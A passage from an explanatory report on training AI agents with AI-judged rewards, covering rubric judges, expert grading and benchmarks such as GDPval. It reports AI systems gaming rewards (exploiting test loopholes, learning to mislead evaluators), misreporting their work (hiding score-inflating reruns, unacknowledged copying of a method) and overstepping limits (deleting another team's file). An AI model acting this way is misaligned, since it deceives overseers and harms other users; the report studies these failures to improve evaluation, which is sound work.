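In the data filter example, suppose the judge notices the missing run and scores the research at 0.3 for the polished report and 0.9 for the candid one. The answers still score 1.0 for the polished report and 0.6 for the candid one. If research gets half credit for the answer that follows, and we leave out the other stages, the signal for research is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for the polished report and 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 for the candid one. Training now discourages moving the log, but it still reinforces the text of the polished answer, including its false average, unless the judge also lowers that answer's score.

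Scoring more stages gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Li and colleagues prove that stage scores bring the training signal closer to the ideal one if the information missing from a final score outweighs the judge's accumulated errors. They don't measure either quantity directly on research tasks, so their evidence for the method comes from training results. They trained the same starting model for 600 steps using either stage scores or scores for the answer only. Stage scores gave a higher average across four research benchmarks, but the comparison used one run of each method and 100 questions per benchmark.

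The full method adds written reflections, in which the model draws lessons from a finished attempt for later ones. After 1,400 steps, the model's average on the four benchmarks, which language models grade, had risen from 49.2 to 55.5. Its average also rose from 67.8 to 73.5 on four search tests whose questions have short, known answers, although the reinforcement learning used only long reports. The agent had therefore become better at finding information as well as at writing reports that judges like.

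The more detailed scoring took one call to the judge to write the criteria for all stages of a question, and one more to score each attempt. Li and colleagues estimate that judging cost 60% to 70% less than in DR Tulu, which checked each criterion separately. The saving comes from having the judge assess a whole trajectory in one reading, but this might also cause it to miss a misplaced log.

### A judge that can investigate

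A judge with access to the company's files could answer the data-filter question by opening the folder of old logs and averaging three numbers. Most of what makes an essay good can't be checked this way. Repeating the experiment would be a stronger test, since an agent could have edited the logs, but if each attempt took eight hours of computing, rerunning them all would roughly double the compute needed for training.

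It is cheaper to investigate once for each task and then grade all the attempts with the results. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, do this for software repairs:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores a copy of the code repository for up to 30 turns.
2. It writes a rubric that covers which files should change, what the repair must do, whether the patch cheats by weakening tests, and whether the code should run properly.
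3. GPT-5 marks each proposed patch against the rubric, without running any code.

Given only the description of one bug, Claude wrote that a patch should target the code for relational operators. After searching the repository, it named the method the patch should add and the class where it belonged. A judge can check the second, more specific criterion much more easily, but it may reject a good repair that takes another approach.

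The researchers had two models write 16 patches for each of 500 real software problems, then used several methods to pick the best patch. The table gives the percentage of problems that the chosen patch solved, according to the original developers' hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| By tests that an agent wrote and ran | 33.6 | 49.0 |
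| By a judge that saw only the problem and the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| By a rubric written after inspecting the repository | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| By the hidden tests (upper limit) | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric recovered 56% to 63% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Writing rubrics without inspecting the repository lowered the solve rate by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, that drop would leave the rubric no better than the judge alone.

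Using the agent's tests to choose patches gave worse results than using a judge that only read the patches. The tests had to work in the repository and also separate good patches from bad ones. Combining tests with rubrics worked better than using either alone. Tools therefore help a judge only as far as it can think of a good check to run. In the example, a judge would have no reason to look in a folder of old files unless it suspected that a run was missing.

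Rubrics can also reveal faults that tests miss. For patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric's criticisms as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause of the bug. It classified the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular fix. Using a rubric with that many unhelpful criticisms as a training reward could penalize a lot of good work.

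Raghavendra and colleagues leave training for future work and expect reward hacking to be one difficulty. They guarded against it by hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge, because earlier work had found that such reasoning can unduly influence verdicts. This seems to conflict with Mohammadi's result that the judge had to see the steps. A reasonable compromise would be to show the judge what the agent did and what the tools returned, and to treat the agent's explanations as claims to check.

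Research agents can benefit from the same kind of preparation. *DEEPRUBRIC* builds each training question and its rubric from a single tree of evidence, so that the rubric covers what the question requires. Its 8-billion-parameter agent matched or beat DR Tulu after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about a thirteenth of what DR Tulu used. The questions changed along with the rubrics, so either could explain the saving. If the rubrics explain it, better rewards can replace a great deal of compute.

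Detecting cheating may require preparing the tasks in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it, and builds loopholes into terminal and coding tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. This gives researchers reliable ground truth about cheating in agentic tasks, but only for the loopholes they planted.

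### Can agents learn the judge?

A judge that is accurate on ordinary work may still fail if the agent discovers what it rewards. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (2026), Girit, Shor and colleagues at Fulcrum Research, a group that studies long-running agents, tested whether agents can discover this from scores alone. The agent wrote instructions for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote poems that Claude Opus 4.6 graded with a hidden rubric. The agent saw the poems and their scores but could request only a limited number of scores. It then had to submit the instructions that would score highest on new topics.

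One rubric rewarded features of John Milton's style. An agent running on Claude Fable 5 began with generic instructions for a skilled poet, and the poems averaged 3.3. It tried modern free verse, formal verse and high Romantic verse, and only the Romantic style did noticeably better, at 4.1. It then looked for features shared by high-scoring poems, added them to the instructions a few at a time, and tested removing them. Poems written with its final instructions averaged 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap between a writer with no guidance and one that could read the rubric. The agent used 478 of the 1,000 scores it was allowed, while training on a learned reward routinely produces hundreds of thousands.

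The experiment shows that current agents can infer a judge's preferences quickly, but it doesn't show them exploiting a judge against anyone's wishes. Pleasing the judge was the assigned task, and there was no separate gold standard for the poems. The rubrics gave partial credit for each feature, which made them easier to learn piece by piece. Greater capability helped when scores were scarce, and Fable 5 beat the other models there, but with the largest budget it did no better than Opus 4.6.

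An agent that keeps notes between attempts might learn about its judge more directly than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy never reads its scores. In RubricEM, the judge that rates the agent's reflections can see the scoring criteria, and the highest-rated reflections go into a memory that the agent can consult in later attempts. A reflection could rate highly for describing what the judge rates highly, as well as for describing how to do good research. Li and colleagues turned this memory off for their main results, so those results don't depend on such notes at test time.

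Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for knowledge of the grader that a policy learns and stores in its weights. They trained models on programming problems using an incomplete test suite with three planted loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They used the complete test suite as the gold standard. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, the proxy reward rose to 0.86, while the gold score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

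At intervals during training, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. The policy began to answer the first question clearly around step 27, the second around step 47, and the third around step 103. It began cheating frequently only at about step 164. Some checkpoints cheated less than 5% of the time but already answered all three questions clearly for many of the solutions. Twenty steps later, such policies cheated 37% of the time on average.

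The knowledge depended on the size of the policy:

| Policy size (parameters) | Cheating solutions for which it answered all three questions clearly | Solutions that cheated at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Testing three sizes isn't enough to locate it precisely. Every size also had the same training budget, so the smallest model may have needed longer training. It may also have been too weak to explain a loophole even if it could use one. If the threshold is real, it could help explain why Mahmoud and colleagues found equal growth in exploitation at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, since all those policies were above it.

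The results are more troubling for developers who rely on repairing rewards. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes during training, the policy moved to the remaining one and used it in 49% to 61% of its solutions. Training on the complete tests instead cut cheating from 40% to 3%, but the policy could explain the loopholes as well as before. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps. A repair can stop the behaviour while leaving the policy able to resume it quickly if a similar flaw reappears.

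The grader in this experiment was a program, and each loophole in it either worked or didn't. A judge's mistakes are usually less clear-cut. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies mostly wrote more of what their judge already overrated, which a policy can do without understanding the judge. A policy that can work out what a test suite fails to check might also work out that its judge never opens the old logs, but these experiments did not test for that.

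Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures this across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. We can't tell from these rates how the companies trained the models, so we can't use them to determine whether better rewards made the difference.

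## Do gains from judged rewards survive expert grading of real work?

Almost all the gains described so far were measured by an AI model's grading of the trained policy's work. The exceptions are limited, because Motwani and colleagues' annotators read only stories from the end of training, and the readers in Meta's blind writing tests were the researchers themselves. AI judges are supposed to predict expert opinion, so grading by independent experts would be much stronger evidence, provided they compare the right pieces of work.

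### What a sound check requires

To isolate the effect of a learned reward, experts have to compare work from the same model before and after training on that reward, without knowing which version produced which piece. They need to be specialists because the mistakes that remain after training tend to read smoothly, such as a single wrong sum in an otherwise correct solution.

The experts also need to grade by their own criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained model's medical answers when it used the training rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without them. Experts who graded only by the rubrics would probably have favoured the trained model too.

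Experts also have to grade several checkpoints, not just the final one, to find out when more training began to do harm. A policy can peak, decline and still finish better than it started, as Mahmoud and colleagues' policy did under the weaker judge. An expert who saw only the first and last versions would call that run a success.

### Research plans graded by experts

A study from Meta meets most of these requirements. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, taught a model to write research plans and had machine-learning experts compare its plans with those of the untrained model. The training worked as follows:

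1. Llama 4 Maverick read published papers and extracted up to three research goals from each, with 15 grading criteria and a reference solution for every goal.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the best goal from each paper and cut its criteria to ten. This left 6,872 goals for training.
3. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, wrote eight plans for each goal.
4. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans with the criteria and the reference solution, which the policy never saw. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding needless cost.

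One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before they use a software tool. Some of its criteria repeated the goal's own requirements, such as full automation. Others covered features the goal didn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop editing.

In early runs the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan meets more criteria. The researchers therefore penalized any plan over 750 words, but did not limit the policy's reasoning beforehand. The penalty makes the experts' verdict easier to interpret, since the trained model could not win just by writing far longer plans.

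The frozen copy's scores kept rising during training, but at about step 120 they diverged from those of Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the same plans on goals outside the training set. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the frozen copy's scores. The copy rated later plans as more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less efficient. Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100.

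Twenty-five experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, then compared plans for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes per assessment, and stated their preferences before they saw the rubric.

| What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
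| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

So training on a judge no stronger than the policy produced a moderate improvement that experts could see. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average plan's score rose from 7.31 to 7.89, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

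Across the criteria, the biggest gain was in meeting the stated requirements, which about half of a typical rubric checked directly. The biggest loss was in feasibility, which the frozen copy had judged poorly. Claude's grading had indicated this loss during training, so a second AI judge can sometimes anticipate what experts will dislike. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% for likely outcomes is the experts' forecast, and an overly complicated plan may do worse in practice than on paper.

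The experts' average preference is much more reliable than their verdict on any one pair. All three agreed on 33 goals, and preferred the trained model on 31 of them. If each expert's choice had been random, with a 70% chance of favoring the trained model on every goal, we would expect them to agree on about 37.

### How well the AI jury predicted the experts

Goel and colleagues gave the experts' instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as well. The majority verdict of these three models matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of goals. This sounds better than it is, because both groups usually preferred the trained model and would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

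$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The jury's kappa was 0.297, which implies chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. Of the individual models, GPT-5 scored highest at 0.44, followed by Gemini at 0.27. Claude scored 0.08 and agreed with the experts exactly half the time.

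The researchers also used Claude as the judge to decide when to stop training. For this, it used rubrics, which may have made it more reliable, but we can't tell whether experts would have put the peak near step 120. They might have kept preferring later plans, or preferred an earlier version to the one they saw.

The jury also disagreed with the experts about individual criteria. When experts marked a criterion as met, the AI judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time, depending on the judge and the version of the model. Experts tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. Scale AI's training judges instead gave too much credit, so an AI judge can be too strict or too lenient.

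The study had no human graders in medicine and other sciences, where the AI jury's rubric scores rose by 12% to 22% in relative terms. When the same jury models chose between medical plans without the rubrics, GPT-5 preferred the trained model's plan 60.7% of the time and Gemini 69.1%, but Claude only 28.5%. Claude agreed poorly with experts on machine learning, so its preference is weak evidence against improvement. But the expert result covers only machine learning, so it can't show whether the medical plans improved.

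Goel and colleagues ran their main training without a KL penalty, after comparing training with and without it on a 4-billion-parameter policy. Claude graded the policy's plans, which met 12.0% of criteria before training, 23.3% after training with the penalty, and 29.7% after training without it. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty worked like early stopping, so the lower score could simply mean that the policy had moved less. But early stopping doesn't explain why some qualities, such as how specific the plans were, got worse late in the run with the penalty and not in the run without it. Goel and colleagues read some of the plans and noticed no obvious exploitation, but experts did not grade plans from these smaller models.

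### The price of finding the peak

The 300 assessments, at 45 minutes each, add up to 225 hours. That was enough to establish a 70% preference, but the differences between neighbouring checkpoints late in a run are likely to be much smaller. The number of independent comparisons needed to tell a true win rate *p* from an even split is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

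The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True win rate of the later checkpoint | Comparisons needed | Hours at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 35 |
| 60% | 190 | 145 |
| 55% | 780 | 590 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 3,700 |

Detecting a 55% win rate at each of five checkpoints would take nearly 3,000 hours. Comparing each checkpoint with the untrained model instead of the previous checkpoint would take even more hours. Distinguishing a checkpoint that beats the untrained model 70% of the time from one that beats it 65% of the time would take almost 1,400 expert comparisons per checkpoint.

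The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent. Three experts who read the same pair of plans will tend to agree, so their verdicts carry less information than verdicts on three different pairs. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.2, the three carry about as much information as 2.1 independent ones. A developer who only wants the overall win rate should therefore collect more tasks before adding experts to each one.

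Human grading on this scale is possible. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 kinds of text-based task. But they were studying how AI capabilities spread across jobs, so they didn't compare the same model before and after a particular stage of training.

It is also hard to make sure that experts do the grading themselves. If an expert secretly delegates the work to a language model, the gold standard is no longer human but the output of another AI judge. In a pilot, Goel and colleagues caught an annotator using a language model, so they hid white text in the instructions that would lead a chatbot to insert a telltale phrase into its answer.

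### GDPval and the work of professionals

The largest public tests of professional work compare released models with people. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might ask for a legal memo, a sales forecast or an engineering design, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

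When OpenAI published the GDPval test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its new model GPT-5.2. OpenAI reportedly left GDPval out of the results it published with GPT-6 Astra, so there may be no expert-graded results for current models.

The blinding was imperfect because experts could sometimes have guessed the model from its style, and Grok's output occasionally identified it by name. Appearance also mattered. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, whereas GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, so a preference for Claude's work doesn't necessarily mean that its content was better.

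A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the sampled work bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. Training on a learned reward could raise the win rate by making ordinary work more polished, without reducing these rare failures.

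OpenAI also built an AI grader for GDPval. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This five-point difference understates the risk of using such a grader as a reward, because experts' disagreements partly cancel out when several of them grade the same work, whereas one AI grader's mistakes are systematic. The grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, probably because AI judges are known to favour their own writing.

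Expert grading of this kind takes longer than grading research plans. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes on average the first time they reviewed a task, so 780 comparisons would take about 1,400 hours. At the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used, this would cost about $67,000 per checkpoint, though they note that experienced specialists cost more. A company training a frontier model could easily afford that. The delay is a bigger obstacle. With 25 experts each working 20 hours a week, grading one checkpoint would take nearly three weeks, so experts can audit a training run but are too slow to supply its reward.

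Scores on the public tasks may now overstate what models can do. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, extended GDPval with tasks it keeps private:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

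Harder tasks would lower every score, but they wouldn't obviously move Fable 5 from last place to first. Some models may have improved specifically on the public tasks, perhaps because their developers trained on similar material. Mercor doesn't state on its leaderboard whether people or models did the grading, so we can't use its figures to extend OpenAI's expert-graded results.

### GDPval-AA has no human judges

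Many recent comparisons of models cite GDPval-AA, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs on OpenAI's 220 public tasks. Despite the similar name, its scores come entirely from AI judges. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, either GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 decides each comparison between two models. The professional's version is not used in the scoring.

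The results are Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866. The reference model is fixed at 1,600, so Claude Opus 5.5 should beat it in about 82% of comparisons. Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points of the leader, well inside the margin of error.

These ratings are useful for comparing models cheaply, but they help little in deciding whether gains from learned rewards are real. A developer may have trained its model against judges much like these three. If so, any behaviour that the training judge wrongly rewarded could also raise the model's rating. Using judges from three companies reduces bias towards one company's models, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all three judges share.

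Human grading can show how much weight experts put on errors that a rubric barely penalizes. Harvey LAB-AA, another benchmark from the same company, tests legal work with rubrics of 44 to 90 criteria per task. Like Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, these did little to penalize errors. But when the legal AI company Harvey asked human experts to choose between thorough answers, their choice often depended on whether an answer contained hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. Artificial Analysis then changed the scoring so that a task earns nothing if the work contains a serious hallucination, however many criteria it meets.

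### Freelance projects and a faked render

The Remote Labor Index sets a higher standard than GDPval. It consists of projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, animation and product design (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three trained evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept each AI result as at least as good as the freelancer's work.

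When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Evaluators in the original work agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is less impressive given that almost every project failed, since evaluators who always voted to reject would have agreed even more often.

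The projects also give mixed evidence about whether longer tasks are harder. On GDPval, models' win rates fell as tasks took professionals longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but easily completed some that would take a person hours.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge. This judge was an agent that opened the files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human verdicts. They then applied it to two newer ones:

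| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models nearly correctly but overstated the newer ones' success by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9. This is some of the clearest evidence that a judge can become less accurate as the work it grades improves, even when nobody trains a model against it. A developer who relied on this judge would have thought agents were progressing much faster than they were.

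One of GPT-5.5's submissions helps explain the error. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A grader has to open the 3D file to see the mismatch. The researchers think the judge failed because current agents are worst at operating such software, and the judge shared this weakness with the agents it graded.

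The researchers found that AI criticism still improved the agents' results in the newer tests, where a separate critic reviewed each draft and returned it for changes until the draft passed or the budget ran out. A model can evidently be good at pointing out faults and still be a poor judge of whether the finished work is acceptable.

### What a rising score can't reveal

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index shows whether learned rewards caused the improvement, because a company changes many things between one model and the next. It may start from a better base model, add more tasks with mechanical verifiers, improve the agent's tools and change its learned rewards.

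Suppose experts score a new model 8 points higher than the previous one. The better base model might have added 7 points and training on checkable tasks 4, while a flawed learned reward lowered the score by 3. Or the learned reward might have added all 8 points and the other changes none. Experts who saw only the two released models would give the same scores in both cases.

Changes to the set-up around a model can also produce a sizeable gain. On GDPval, a better prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 percentage points without any training. The prompt included instructions to check files by viewing them as images. On the Remote Labor Index, the newer agents had better software and larger budgets as well as the critic. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the limit in the original tests was $30.

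Human-graded progress is evidence against the strongest pessimistic forecast, that models have already stopped improving at open-ended professional work. Rewards could still be a bottleneck if better ones would make progress faster. The tests also leave out much of what makes professional work open-ended. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

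A developer could answer this question directly by saving a copy of the model just before training with learned rewards begins. Experts would then compare its work with that of later versions given the same prompts, tools and budget. If the AI judge graded the same work, the developer could also see whether it overrated the later versions more. The Remote Labor Index can't show whether GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were trained in ways that happened to exploit judges or simply became good enough to produce work whose faults are harder to see.

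### When the experts are misled

A sound expert check still depends on the experts noticing what is wrong. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by using rewards based on human preferences to train two models, one to answer questions about long texts and the other to write programs. After training, evaluators were more likely to approve the models' work, but the work was no more correct. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

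The models learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers and to write programs whose faults were harder to find, though the researchers hadn't asked them to deceive anyone. The experiment shows that blinded human evaluators can come to favor a model's work more even when its quality hasn't improved. But the models were older and much weaker than today's, and the evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, whereas Goel and colleagues' experts had 45 minutes and GDPval's usually took more than an hour. The experiment therefore doesn't show that specialists with enough time would make the same mistakes.

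In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the same kind of model only for correctness, using the answer key or the complete set of program tests. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model wasn't rewarded for explaining itself well, so evaluators often said they were unsure about its answers.

This complicates any comparison between learned rewards and mechanical verifiers. Experts who only read the results could prefer a policy trained on a judge's scores because it explains its work persuasively, even if a policy trained on an answer key does better work but explains it badly. They are less likely to make this mistake if they can open the files, run the code and check the sources, as the evaluators of the bathroom project did when they found the crude 3D model behind the picture.

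Developers could also add work with known errors to what the experts grade at each checkpoint and measure how many of those errors they miss. The errors would have to resemble the policy's own, because experts who catch obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones. If experts missed more errors when the work was written in the style of later checkpoints, their growing preference for the policy's work might be partly because its errors are better hidden.

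## Does skill from checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

If models learn general skills from tasks that a program can check, flawed learned rewards matter less, because developers can do most of their training without judges. Events in 2026 seem to count against such transfer. AI proved two long-standing conjectures in November, but earlier that year, agents attempting open-ended research wrote papers that experts rejected. However, the two kinds of work differ in several ways besides whether a program can check the results.

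### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. That conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, is about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs, and it had been open since the late 1970s.

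Developers can use a checker like Lean to score proofs during training, and a model can use it while working to check that a step is valid before building on it. So we can't tell from the proofs how well the same models would do without a checker. A person also supplied some of the judgment, since Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

Mathematical skill may not come only from checkable training, either. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, which people graded. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, wrote that progress on such proofs required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. His colleague Noam Brown credited new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Neither researcher explained the techniques in his statement. If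 they included a learned judge, the olympiad result is partly a success for learned rewards. But a proof is either valid or not, even when no program can check it, so it is probably easier to judge than a research plan.

### Two papers and their reviewers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the character of the data given to a tabular model has changed.

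The papers' original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising directions, helped set the budgets, and graded the results as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same problems, so they could judge the agent's progress in detail. Their findings weren't online, so the agent couldn't look them up.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for experiments, and a computer with full web access. It could also consult AI reviewers, including one that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

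The original authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other paper 1 (strong reject). Engineering failures did not cause these low scores. The agents repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

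The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into trouble. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than starting again. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. A policy trained against several judges could similarly learn to write for whichever judge is easiest to please.

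Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between producing research and judging it. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward and might see quick progress. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. An easy way to test whether these reviewers can tell the difference would be to give them some accepted human papers.

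The researchers repeated the data-change question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for agents, to check whether their set-up had held Claude back. The new agent found a realistic dataset, which Claude had mostly done without, but its experiments were too small and it made no new contribution. It used up its model budget in just over two days.

The test covered only two questions. The graders had already answered them in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Still, neither grade was close to the threshold for acceptance, and the researchers have released the experts' reviews so that others can check them.

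### Rediscovering a training method

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a research problem that did have a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which a model has to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from feedback on its own failed attempts, such as error messages (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

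On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one happened to score well. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye credit the technique with 15%, and this remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

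Both models overstated their results. They acknowledged in their records that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 noted that its only reason for rerunning was to find a checkpoint that scored higher. Yet Sol left the reruns out of its write-up entirely, and Fable 5 gave them no more than a brief mention. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. One possible reason for the difference is that luck can raise a numerical score but is less likely to persuade a reviewer who reads the whole paper.

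Fable 5's failure may partly reflect limits that Anthropic deliberately placed on its abilities in frontier AI research, though these can't explain Sol's result. Kirgis and colleagues note the limits and give them as the reason they didn't test Fable 5 themselves.

Models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as finding it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments gave negative results. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

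The agents failed here even though the task had a score to aim at. Each attempt required a training run, so they could make far fewer attempts than a model that checks steps of a proof.

Newer models do help a lot with research tasks that can be scored quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent up to eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Inventing a method and speeding up a script are both AI research tasks with numerical scores, so whether a program can check the result doesn't by itself predict how well AI will do.

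### Training on mathematics alone

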